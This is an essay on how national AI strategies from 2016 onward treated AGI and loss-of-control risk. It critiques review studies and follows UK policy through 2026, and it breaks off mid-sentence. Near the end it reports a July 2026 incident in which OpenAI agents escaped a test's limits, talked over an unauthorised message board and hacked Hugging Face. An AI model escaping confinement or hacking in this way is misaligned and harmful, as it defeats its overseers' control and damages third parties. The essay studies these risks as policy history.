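*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 guidelines and marked which of 22 issues each one discussed in at least a paragraph. Isolated mentions did not count unless a guideline was so short that it contained only such mentions. AGI was not one of the issues, but Hagendorff wrote that the guidelines do not discuss it.

Hagendorff's finding is wrong for several documents in the sample. The White House report of October 2016 discusses general AI and superintelligence on parts of two pages. The 766-word Beijing AI Principles mention both. OpenAI's 441-word charter is mainly about how the organisation will behave on the way to AGI. The White House passage easily meets Hagendorff's requirement of a paragraph, and the other two texts are short enough for brief mentions to count.

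Hagendorff thought the supposed omission was justifiable because AGI was "purely speculative", and wrote that "real" experts generally considered strong AI rather absurd. That is hard to reconcile with the same paragraph's citation of Müller and Bostrom's survey as evidence that significant parts of the AI community saw AGI and its dangers as likely. A reader who expects a subject to be absent, and thinks it should be, may also be less likely to notice it.

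Hagendorff excluded the House of Lords report and Smart Dubai's principles because they referred only to a national context. Smart Dubai had been among the most explicit of all public bodies about AGI. Corrêa and colleagues repeated the error when they listed the lack of discussion of long-term risks among Hagendorff's findings and cited it as a reason for their own review.

### Studies that never coded for it

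Corrêa and colleagues also describe two widely cited reviews. Jobin and colleagues found eleven principles in 84 documents, including transparency, justice and privacy. Fjeld and colleagues found eight themes in 36 documents. Neither list includes AGI or existential risk.

The Brookings sample of 34 national plans is much closer to the subject, but the results don't help either, because none of the five aims its analysts coded concerned AGI or long-term risk. They found that democracies did more than authoritarian states to address ethics and governance. A warning about superintelligence could at most have counted as "governance", a category that also covered rules for ordinary software.

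Another comparison covered 31 strategies published from 2017 to 2021. Its analysts first sorted governments' plans into thirteen functions, such as training, research and regulation. They then used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same documents, and chose three groups, which they named development, control and promotion. They had no category for long-term risk, and the topic model was very unlikely to produce one because it mainly picks up the vocabulary that dominates a text. One paragraph on superintelligence in an 80-page strategy would barely affect the result.

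The label "control" is also misleading for anyone interested in loss of control. It covered ethics, regulation, data and national security, and made up more than 70 percent of the German strategy, even though Germany had defined AI to exclude strong AI.

In the largest comparison, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national strategies, nearly half of them from 2017 to 2020. Support for research appeared in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68, while only 23 had goals concerning human rights and 15 concerning national security. The results include no category for AGI or catastrophe.

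This absence is slightly more informative than the others, because Faveri and Bhasin built their categories from patterns in the texts instead of starting with a fixed list. If AGI had been a common theme, they would probably have noticed it. They even kept categories for topics that strategies rarely mentioned, such as collective debate. But they could still have missed a few sentences in five or six strategies, or filed them under ethics.

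### Two opposite claims

In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) examined official documents from eleven countries and several international organisations. They reported that none of the countries' documents addresses AGI, which is the strongest claim that the strategies left it out. They counted how often ten keywords occurred (risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, explainable and ethic), but AGI was not one of them, so the counts can't support the claim.

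The appendix by Koundouri and colleagues contradicts this claim. It includes India's strategy of June 2018, which defines general AI and superintelligence, and Russia's decree of October 2019, which makes "universal (strong)" AI a research aim. In their conclusion, they make the narrower claim that the term "AGI" does not appear in the laws they examined. That could be true even if the drafters addressed the subject under another name. Russia is also missing from the keyword table, although it is in the appendix.

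The sample does not represent the first wave well. For the United States, it contains two memoranda from April 2025 on how federal agencies use and buy AI. For Britain, it contains an action plan and a bill from 2025, and for China, mainly rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. It omits the Obama White House report, the House of Lords report and China's 2017 plan.

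Mixing laws with strategies also distorts the frequencies. "Risk" makes up 0.885 percent of the words in the EU's AI Act, about 17 times its share in Norway's 2020 strategy (0.053 percent). The Act uses "high-risk" as a legal category and has to repeat the term whenever a rule applies to that category, so the difference reflects legal drafting at least as much as how worried each authority was.

Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, come close to claiming the opposite. They write in their introduction that policy documents appeal to concepts such as superintelligence and the technological singularity, but they cite Bostrom's book and one by Murray Shanahan, neither of which is a policy document. They studied how 22 European strategies use emotions such as fear and hope, and did not set out to count these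 terms.

A few European documents mention the singularity or superintelligence. The EU expert group named superintelligence in a footnote. The French parliamentary office counted the singularity among the myths about AI, so "appeal to" is an odd description of what it did. Neither the "appeal to" claim nor the one by Koundouri and colleagues is reliable evidence of how often first-wave strategies discussed AGI.

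### One paragraph, two verdicts

The American research plan of October 2016 has a paragraph that asks for safety research on AI systems able to rewrite their own software.

This paragraph contains none of the three AGI keywords that Zeng and colleagues chose. It contains the word "safety", so the program would group it with passages on crash tests and software checks, and count it as covering safety but not AGI.

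The paragraph describes a machine that could change itself in ways no person had designed. It might escape before people had finished evaluating it, or abandon its original goals. The drafters wanted research but did not require or fund it, so the paragraph is best classified as a referral to research on loss of control.

Even on this reading, the drafters may not have meant AGI, because a program that planned deliveries could rewrite its own code and still be unable to do anything else. Researchers classifying the strategies need to record AGI and loss of control separately to capture this difference. Schiff and colleagues put AGI and existential threats under one heading, and a case like this doesn't clearly fit there.

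The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. The House of Lords committee mentioned superintelligent machines in its summary to say that the real risks were more mundane. A keyword count would include this as coverage of superintelligence, even though a reader would see that the committee was discounting it.

### False matches and missed passages

"General-purpose" is an especially common false match. Chinese officials used the same word for computer chips in 2017, and the EU's AI Act uses the English phrase for models that can do many tasks, which need not match a person at all of them. "Control" is an even less reliable search term. Fjeld and colleagues found the theme "Human Control of Technology" in 69 percent of their documents, but that theme could include a bank customer's right to have a person review a refused loan. Zeng and colleagues noticed the same problem with "self-improvement",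 which one set of principles treated as a dangerous ability in an AI system and another recommended to AI researchers.

Searches miss passages for several reasons. Translators may choose another term or lose the idea, and a widely used English version of China's plan lost its only reference to general AI this way. Researchers who work only in English never see some strategies. The topic model of 31 strategies left out seven others, including those of Italy, Poland and Brazil, because the analysts could not find them in English. The analysts also left out the French strategy because it covered more than AI.

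Searches that leave out footnotes can also miss mentions of AGI. In the EU expert group's final guidelines, the main text refers vaguely to long-term concerns and only a footnote names AGI. The White House, too, put much of its reasoning about general AI in footnotes.

A longer list of keywords finds more relevant passages but also more false matches. Suppose that 8 of 40 strategies discuss AGI. A search for "AGI" might find 4 of them and nothing else, while a search that added "general", "strong" and "control" might find all 8 plus 25 irrelevant strategies. The longer list is better if someone then reads every match in context, preferably in the original language. Without that reading, the estimated share of strategies that discuss AGI would be 10 percent with the short list and 83 percent with the long one, when the correct figure is 20 percent.

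### The documents by treatment

The table sorts the main first-wave documents by how their drafters treated AGI and catastrophe. It can't be used to estimate how often strategies mentioned either subject, because many of these documents drew attention for their statements about AGI. It also omits strategies such as Canada's and Singapore's, whose main goals do not concern AGI, because only a full-text search could confirm that they never mention it.

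| Document | Issued by | Treatment | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, October 2016 | Government | Explicit discounting; referral to research | Superintelligence should have little impact on current policy, but researchers should study longer-term challenges |
| American research plan, 2016 and 2019 | Government | AGI as a goal; referral to research | Wants general AI, and separately asks for research on self-modifying systems |
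| White House update on the Select Committee, November 2018 | Government | Silence | Three pages on research, data, computing and training |
| JASON study, 2017 | Advisers | Explicit discounting | Existential fears seem "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists |
| House of Commons committee, October 2016 | Parliament | No clear fit | Quotes Hawking's warning without agreeing or disagreeing |
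| House of Lords committee, April 2018 | Parliament | Exclusion by definition; explicit discounting | "AI" means narrow AI, and the real risks are more mundane |
| China's development plan, July 2017 | Government | Possibly AGI as a goal; possibly referral to research | Depends on the meaning of one phrase about general AI and another about "robot alienation" |
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Research institutes and companies | Referral to research | Continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence |
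| Russian strategy, October 2019 | Government | AGI as a goal | Research towards universal AI, with a vague mention of negative consequences |
| Japanese draft guidelines, July 2017 | Advisers | Acknowledged concern | Developers should pay attention to controllability, including shutdown |
| South Korean ethics standards, December 2020 | Government | Exclusion by definition | Do not assume strong AI, which they define as conscious |
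| Indian strategy, June 2018 | Government think tank | Closest to explicit discounting | Defines superintelligence and adds that machines may never surpass people |
| Smart Dubai principles, January 2019 | City agency | Acknowledged concern | Governance models for AGI, and disclosure of work on self-improving AI |
| Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Member of the European Parliament | Acknowledged concern | People might lose control and put the survival of the species at risk |
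| European Parliament resolution, February 2017 | Parliament | Referral to research | Research into possible long-term risks, after members cut the warning |
| European Economic and Social Committee opinion, May 2017 | Advisers | Acknowledged concern | Lists superintelligence among eleven areas of concern |
| EU expert group's draft, December 2018 | Advisers | Acknowledged concern; referral to research | Possible very high harm, and spending to reduce uncertainty |
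| EU expert group's final guidelines, April 2019 | Advisers | Weakly acknowledged concern | Regular assessments, with a note that many experts think the concerns unrealistic |
| French parliamentary office, March 2017 | Parliament | Explicit discounting | No risk from superintelligence in the short or medium term |
| Villani report, March 2018 | Advisers | Explicit discounting | Existential threats are purely speculative |
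| German strategy, November 2018 | Government | Exclusion by definition | Follows the "weak" AI position |

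## Why governments planned for narrow AI

Most drafters who left AGI out of their plans did not record why. Those who did usually cited the state of the technology or expert opinion. The purpose of the documents, the urgency of existing problems and the fear of sounding alarmist probably mattered too, but officials had less reason to write those down.

### What the technology could do

In 2016 each AI system did one job. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) makes this point most fully. It was the first report from AI100, a Stanford University project to assess the field every few years for a century. The seventeen-member study panel wrote that each application needed years of focused research and "a careful, unique construction", and found no sign that a "general purpose" AI existed.

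Barbara Grosz, who had chaired the project's standing committee, and Peter Stone, who had chaired its panel, explained why people find this hard to accept in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018). A person who can drive a car can usually fold laundry, so people tend to expect the same of a machine. But the two tasks required very different algorithms, and progress on one brought little progress on the other.

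Oren Etzioni, who sat on the Stanford panel, ran the Allen Institute for AI, which tested how much machines understood by offering $50,000 for software that could pass a standard American science exam for eighth-graders, who are about 13. More than 780 teams worked on it for several months, and none scored above 60 percent, even though the questions were all multiple choice. A question might ask whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducts electricity best, and a program could guess the answer because "iron" and "electricity" often occur together in text. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Etzioni called such systems "narrow savants". He added that AlphaGo had processed 30 million positions, whereas no student can prepare for an exam by studying 30 million past exams.

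If every application needs its own method, it makes sense for a government to plan by application, with the transport ministry handling cars and the health ministry handling diagnosis. Officials had no general system to write a policy about. The White House gave this technical reason in 2016, and the House of Lords committee cited the lack of progress towards AGI in 2018.

The White House's National Science and Technology Council also recorded evidence that AI might not stay narrow. It wrote that the pace of improvement since about 2010 had "surprised AI experts". On a popular image-recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent. The Council stressed that each narrow application seemed to need specific methods, but two pages later it described machine learning as "a more general approach to finding solutions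 for many different problems". Both statements were true, because engineers used one approach but trained a separate system for each job. An official who gave more weight to the general approach would have been less confident that AI would stay narrow.

AI soon did well on the science exam. In September 2019 Etzioni's own institute announced that its program Aristo had correctly answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade exam, excluding those with diagrams. Aristo was still narrow, but it relied on language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, a technique not designed for science exams.

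The technology also cannot explain why governments that observed the same systems made different decisions. Germany planned only for "weak" AI in November 2018, and Russia made "universal" AI a research aim eleven months later. By then, Japan's advisers had drafted guidelines that could extend to general systems.

### The experts officials heard

The Stanford panel found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own or was likely to do so soon. It also wrote, without arguing for it, that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

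The panel's instructions limited what it could find. The standing committee had asked it about life in a typical North American city in 2030, and the panel studied eight areas, such as transport, health care and entertainment. Military uses were outside its scope. The panel could reasonably conclude that AGI would not matter by 2030, but it had not studied 2050. The project's founders had wanted a longer view, and AI100's *Reflections and Framing* refers to studying the "long-term futures of AI".

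Grosz and Stone acknowledged that the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. That choice gave the report its calm tone, so the tone is not independent evidence against the pessimists. A critic in HuffPost thought the report's main message was "don't be afraid".

Officials listened to these experts. In May 2016 Etzioni opened the first White House workshop. *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) reports that Etzioni argued there was plenty of time to deal with AGI later and that people should concentrate on issues like jobs and privacy. Conn thought this set the tone for the day. In February 2017 Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak when he announced that the country would have an AI strategy. Grosz and Stone believed that their report had helped shape the White House workshops. This is unlikely, because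 the last workshop took place in July 2016 and the report came out that September. But the panel's members could have influenced the workshops in person, and the White House cited the Stanford report in its own report.

### Etzioni's survey

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are elected for significant and sustained contributions to the field. The question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows answered.

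| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September, three weeks before the White House report. The headline said that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

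Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey had asked when experts expected superintelligence, not whether they thought it dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", which Etzioni's reading treated as seeing no threat. They pointed out that the same figures could have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

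Dafoe and Russell were right about the question, and its wording had other faults. The answer "More than 25 years" covered both 2042 and the year 3000. The survey also asked for a date instead of a probability, so a fellow who saw a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably have given the same answer as one who saw a 1 percent chance. Etzioni later overstated the result further. In his interview with Scientific American, he used it to support the claim that human-level AI was at least 25 years away, and said the question was about a system "as smart as people are in the broad sense". The survey had asked about a system much smarter than the best human brains, and such a system would probably take longer to build.

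Some of Dafoe and Russell's own evidence was weak. They cited Müller and Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly, but only 29 replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

Headlines exaggerated the disagreement between the two sides. Etzioni told the magazine Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a timescale of 50 or 100 years. In his 2 November reply to Dafoe and Russell, he apologised for quoting an anonymous comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump and wrote that the White House report had partly eased his worry about the media misrepresenting Bostrom's work. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether anyone needed to start work on the danger now.

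Some experts therefore gave officials a respectable reason to wait, but others gave them reasons to prepare. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* profiled several established researchers who took the danger seriously. David McAllester, a fellow of the association that Etzioni surveyed, thought that machines would inevitably learn to design smarter versions of themselves.

A larger survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found very wide disagreement. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, several respondents were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others put the chance at 20 percent or less by 2100. Officials therefore had to choose whom to believe, and we still need to explain why most chose the sceptics.

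### What the strategies were for

Ministries responsible for the economy, research or digital policy wrote most of the strategies. Denmark's came from the finance and business ministries, Sweden's from the enterprise ministry and Finland's from the ministry of economic affairs and employment. These ministries wanted investment, skilled workers and more companies using AI. Their officials can take credit when a factory installs better software, but they usually have no budget or authority to prepare for loss of control over AI. A department for security or civil emergencies would be better suited to that work.

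The best evidence on how purpose shaped the texts comes from *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021), which compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found much the same story in all four. Leaders describe AI as a historic force that will inevitably transform society. They warn that the country must keep up with its rivals or decline, and present their own leadership as the way to turn upheaval into prosperity. China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition, and the German government wrote in its high-tech strategy that "the fast beat the slow".

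Governments had different aims for AI, but narrow AI could serve all of them. Germany emphasised manufacturing, and France emphasised medicine and the environment. The Trump administration emphasised American workers and industry, and China emphasised public services and social order.

The story also made restraint look like defeat, because if AI is coming anyway and rivals gain from any delay, a government that slows down only hurts itself. Some responses to the danger of AGI, such as an agreement between rivals to limit what they build, require governments to believe they can choose how fast AI develops. Bareis and Katzenbach noticed that leaders contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable while also claiming they could steer it.

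Bareis and Katzenbach's analysis is good evidence about the strategies' rhetoric but weaker evidence about governments' motives, because they studied finished documents and not how officials drafted them. They also called the imminent arrival of general AI a myth, so they had little reason to ask why the strategies gave it so little space.

They also argue that bleak scenarios, such as an arms race or the loss of billions of jobs, can help leaders justify unpopular decisions. If so, a promotional document doesn't have to avoid frightening subjects, and a minister who wanted a bigger research budget could have cited the threat of superintelligence to justify it.

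The purpose of the strategies also does not explain some of the clearest dismissals. The House of Lords committee did not have to attract investors, and JASON was advising the Pentagon on science, yet both discounted the danger. Russia's strategy was as concerned with national advantage as any, and it included general AI. The wish for investment probably explains why many ministries did not raise the subject, but it is a much weaker explanation for why others raised it and then set it aside.

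### Harms that were already happening

People already harmed by AI could complain, and agencies had the power to help them. Conn reports that at the second White House workshop, two officials, Roy Austin and Lynn Overmann, described the difficulty of using biased programs in policing and criminal justice. Terah Lyons, the executive secretary of the subcommittee that wrote the White House report, was still concerned about jobs after she left government. In Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* (2017), she doubted that the new administration had absorbed Obama's warning about automation.

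Some people went further and argued that talk of superintelligence makes present harms worse by distracting people from them. Etzioni accepted that AI might conceivably doom humanity in the very long run, but did not want this to distract from "real issues" like jobs and weapons. More recently, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They think such speculation harms efforts to regulate the damage AI is already doing.

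The argument depends on long-term concerns taking time or money from present ones. This could easily happen to a small team with six months to write a strategy, but there is little sign of it in the first wave. The White House spent about two pages on general AI and still covered bias, jobs and weapons. Many governments that wrote little about AGI also wrote little about people's rights. Fewer than a third of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded had human rights goals. In the rest, a focus on economic growth is a more likely reason for neglecting AGI than concern for people whom AI was already harming.

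Others replied that the two kinds of work overlap. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both studied the future of AI at Cambridge, argued in 2019 that dividing the field into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake. Research that makes software more reliable or easier to understand can help with later systems, and the institutions people build for today's AI will affect how they handle more powerful AI. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led the ethics panel of the AI company Lucid, had made a similar point to Conn in 2016. She thought that learning to explain the decisions of software governments already used would make later systems easier to understand.

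Conn also describes how Stephen Smith's team, while designing traffic lights that anticipate traffic, failed to take pedestrians into account in an early version. Engineers can correct such a mistake once they notice it at a junction. If the designers of a far more capable system left something equally important out of its goals, they might not be able to correct it.

In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone showed that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will occur, how certain they are and how extreme they might be. The answer to one does not determine the others. Narrow AI in nuclear command, for example, could do harm as extreme as almost any that people feared from AGI. Few of the governments that wanted to plan only for existing technology discussed catastrophe, even though such risks gave them reason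 to.

However, the overlap is only partial, and the same limit applies to the White House's claim that policy should be almost the same either way. The overlap gives governments a good reason to begin with present harms, but they would still need to ask which long-term problems that work leaves unsolved.

### The fear of sounding alarmist

The Stanford panel described the frightening machines of films and novels as fictional, and worried that fear of them could do harm. It expected that if society approached AI mainly with suspicion, this would slow the technology or "drive it underground", which would hinder work on safety. It called poorly informed regulation that stifled innovation "a tragic mistake".

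Officials had similar worries. At the Pittsburgh workshop on safety, a National Security Council staff member compared AI to genetically modified crops, which had failed in Europe after a public backlash. An official who feared a similar backlash against AI had a reason not to mention extinction in a government report. Nick Jennings had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same crops, that governments should talk to the public early.

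Direct evidence of this motive is scarce, since few officials would admit to leaving something out for fear of ridicule. Tim Clement-Jones came closest when he distanced his committee from Elon Musk in the House of Lords debate. The reported threats to resign from the EU's expert group also suggest that some experts thought the subject would damage their credibility.

However, the White House printed the word "extinct" with no obvious political damage. Fear of an AI takeover even had some uses. Large technology companies set up the Partnership on AI, and Etzioni thought they did so in response to such fears. He considered the fears overblown but still welcomed the partnership. Lyons later led it and described its work to Congress in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018).

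The White House subcommittee also seems to have believed its own report, despite Hibbard's suspicions. Ed Felten, who co-chaired it, still called himself a "Singularity skeptic" in January 2018, a year after he left government, when he had no official reason to reassure anyone.

Felten explained part of his doubt in a second post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. He argued that I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on how much extra intelligence helps in designing machines, and used chess as a comparison. In the usual chess rating system, a player with a 100-point lead can expect to win about 64 percent of the time. Since the 1980s, computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially, but the programs' ratings had risen in roughly a straight line.

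If designing machines is like chess, Felten suggested, the rate at which intelligence grows might be proportional to its logarithm:

dI/dt = k log I

Here I is the machine's intelligence, t is time and k is a constant. Because the logarithm of a million is only twice the logarithm of a thousand, a machine with an intelligence of a million units would improve only twice as fast as one with a thousand units, and growth would be barely faster than linear. Felten thought this plausible enough to put the burden of proof on those who expected an intelligence explosion, though he did not claim to know that machine design works this way.

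This is a strong objection to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. Chess programs improved along a roughly straight line and still overtook every human player. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also objected, in a comment on Felten's first post, that faster-than-exponential growth has happened before. The human population once grew by about 0.001 percent a year and later by about 1 percent.

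### Whether the choice was reasonable

Whether officials were right to plan for narrow AI depends on what they could have known about the technology, the range of expert opinion and the other uses of their time. Explaining their choice does not justify it. A ministry may have ignored AGI because it wanted to attract investors, but that is not evidence about how dangerous AGI is. AGI's association with science fiction is not evidence either, since novelists wrote about submarines and journeys to the Moon long before engineers made them possible.

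On that evidence, there is a good case for governments' decision to plan for narrow AI. No existing system came close to a person's range of abilities. None of the 80 fellows in Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within 10 years, and only six expected it within 25. Most strategies set goals for the next five or ten years, and governments could revise them, as Germany did after two years. Officials could act on biased software immediately, while even the people most worried about superintelligence were mainly asking for research.

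The sceptics' doubts persisted after 2020. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that the growth assumptions behind a rapid leap to superintelligence lacked support. In March 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. That finding concerned only one route to AGI, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

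The first argument against the officials is that confident forecasts have a poor record. Dafoe and Russell recalled that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The episode shows that a field can change quickly even when its leading expert sees no way forward, though one case cannot show how often eminent sceptics are wrong. More recently, the White House's own report acknowledged that progress in AI had already surprised the experts.

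Even people who agreed with the sceptics about timing had reason to want more than most governments provided. In 2020 Etzioni published a list of warning signs that AGI might be coming, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises the list, which included software that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that pass limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to imitate a person in conversation. Etzioni expected people to have enough time to act once such signs appeared.

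His plan works only if someone is watching for the signs and can tell a government to reconsider. Public reporting on the White House's milestones most likely lapsed, and British ministers never set up the commission that MPs wanted. Governments could reasonably devote most of a strategy to narrow AI in those years, but it is much harder to defend leaving nobody clearly responsible for noticing when that stopped being reasonable. The job would have needed only a few officials and did not require anyone to believe that AGI was near.

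## How the same governments revised their judgement, 2021–2026

In September 2021, the UK's *National AI Strategy* promised a "more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI" and gave the Office for AI, a small policy team, the job of coordinating work on long-term safety. Most first-wave governments had assigned such work to no one. Other governments also began to treat loss of control as a policy issue, though the United States later dropped most of what it had introduced.

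### Britain's sentence on AGI

Near the end of the strategy, ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose goals conflict with what people want. They wrote that it could change Britain and the world unpredictably.

The British government's "first focus" was still on existing systems, and most of its strategy is about skills, investment and data. But it wrote that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". On the same page it linked to Dafoe and Russell's article answering Etzioni's survey, now siding with them in the 2016 dispute over whether experts were worried.

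Two of the ten governance actions followed from this, though neither placed any duty on companies. Officials would assess long-term AI safety, starting with how much technical expertise the government had. They would also work with the security services, the military and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

The strategy does not name the person who drafted the sentence, but researchers on extreme risks had been close to government that summer. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021). Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, and Angus Mercer was a former government adviser. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* quotes the minister Penny Mordaunt, who said in July that officials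 needed to follow the Oxford institute's work on "the prospects of humanity against AI". In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord had also proposed a government unit to research AI and biosecurity risks.

When the strategy appeared, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh praised its commitments on long-term risk, offered their institutes' help and asked ministers to pay for the work in the next spending review. These researchers probably influenced the text, though officials had seen GPT-3 the year before and might have reached the same view on their own. In 2016, people from the same two institutes, in Oxford and Cambridge, had asked MPs to prepare for advanced AI.

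The sentence had little effect on regulation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a July 2022 policy paper in which ministers told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". A regulator could easily have classed AGI as a hypothetical risk.

### Bletchley

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made many people doubt that existing regulators could cope. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes him recalling that the pace of development was "surprising even to them".

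In October 2023 a UK government paper on the most advanced models argued that a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, so a model could be dangerous "without being an AGI". This corrected a weakness in much first-wave thinking. In 2018 the Lords committee and the German government had excluded AGI by definition, and had therefore left out most discussion of loss of control. On the newer view, officials can consider whether people would be able to stop a system without first deciding whether it counts as AGI.

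The following month Britain hosted governments and companies at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the declaration, in which governments recognised risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories called it especially urgent to understand such risks, according to the House of Lords Library, but did not agree to limit what anyone could build.

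Sunak's government also launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, including behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The institute was fairly close to the permanent body that Huw Price asked MPs for in 2016.

### The backlash

In *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that government policy had moved too far towards a narrow view of AI safety. The committee thought fears for humanity's existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract ministers from nearer problems and from the technology's benefits. It still wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models.

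Unlike their colleagues in 2018, these peers gave timeframes. They thought it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. The three-year forecast runs to February 2027 and will probably hold, but this would only slightly support the committee's view, because few of the people who feared extinction expected it so soon.

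Governments had also lost enthusiasm for the subject by the Paris summit of February 2025. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the other leaders that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Days later, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name seems to have changed little in its work on loss of control, since the House of Lords Library describes the institute's control and alignment teams as still active in January 2026.

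Labour's promised AI law is a better measure of how far attention had moved. The party's 2024 manifesto committed it to binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. By January 2026 the government had not published a bill, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, preferred action in specific areas to one large law.

### The Lords return to superintelligence

In October 2025 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", though he said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". The warning led to a short debate in the Lords on 8 January 2026, in which Tim Clement-Jones spoke. In 2018 he had told the House that his committee was certainly not of the school of Elon Musk. In *AI Systems*, Clement-Jones (2026) called for binding legislation "ahead of AGI or superintelligence" and said that voluntary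 approaches were failing.

Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AGI was possible by 2030. He said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and the government would regulate most AI at the point of use. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong said ministers had to be careful about the level at which they regulated, which did not really answer the objection. This approach, like the European Commission's 2020 white paper, left no regulator responsible for a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

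Peers returned to the subject three times in the next four weeks. On 26 January, according to the parliamentary record on Westminster Brief, one peer quoted the AI Security Institute's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". On 29 January, in *Superintelligent AI Debate*, Tarassenko called a moratorium unenforceable. He wanted ministers to consult on regulating general AI and on a legal power to make companies open their models for testing, because the institute relied on the companies' consent.

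Westminster Brief (2026) also reproduces the exchange of 3 February, which was less productive. A peer asked for an expert commission on superintelligent AI, and the minister described the institute's tests but did not agree to a commission. Another peer asked whether Britain might follow California in requiring developers to assess catastrophic risks before releasing a model. The minister said that the government "must do more" and discussed skills and small businesses.

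Funding followed a similar pattern. The government's fund for alignment research grew from up to £15 million in January to up to £27 million by March (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The unit that supports British AI companies had about £500 million. The Spectator Australia (2026) published the criticism that a government that really expected AGI "would be treating it like a national emergency".

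### From the July incident to the Manchester Compact

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped the limits of a test. They communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the incident in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

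This was a failure of confinement, a problem that the American research plan had listed in 2016 and that a minister could still have called theoretical before July. The agents got past their restraints but did not put themselves permanently beyond correction, so it was a limited loss of control.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that people "must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

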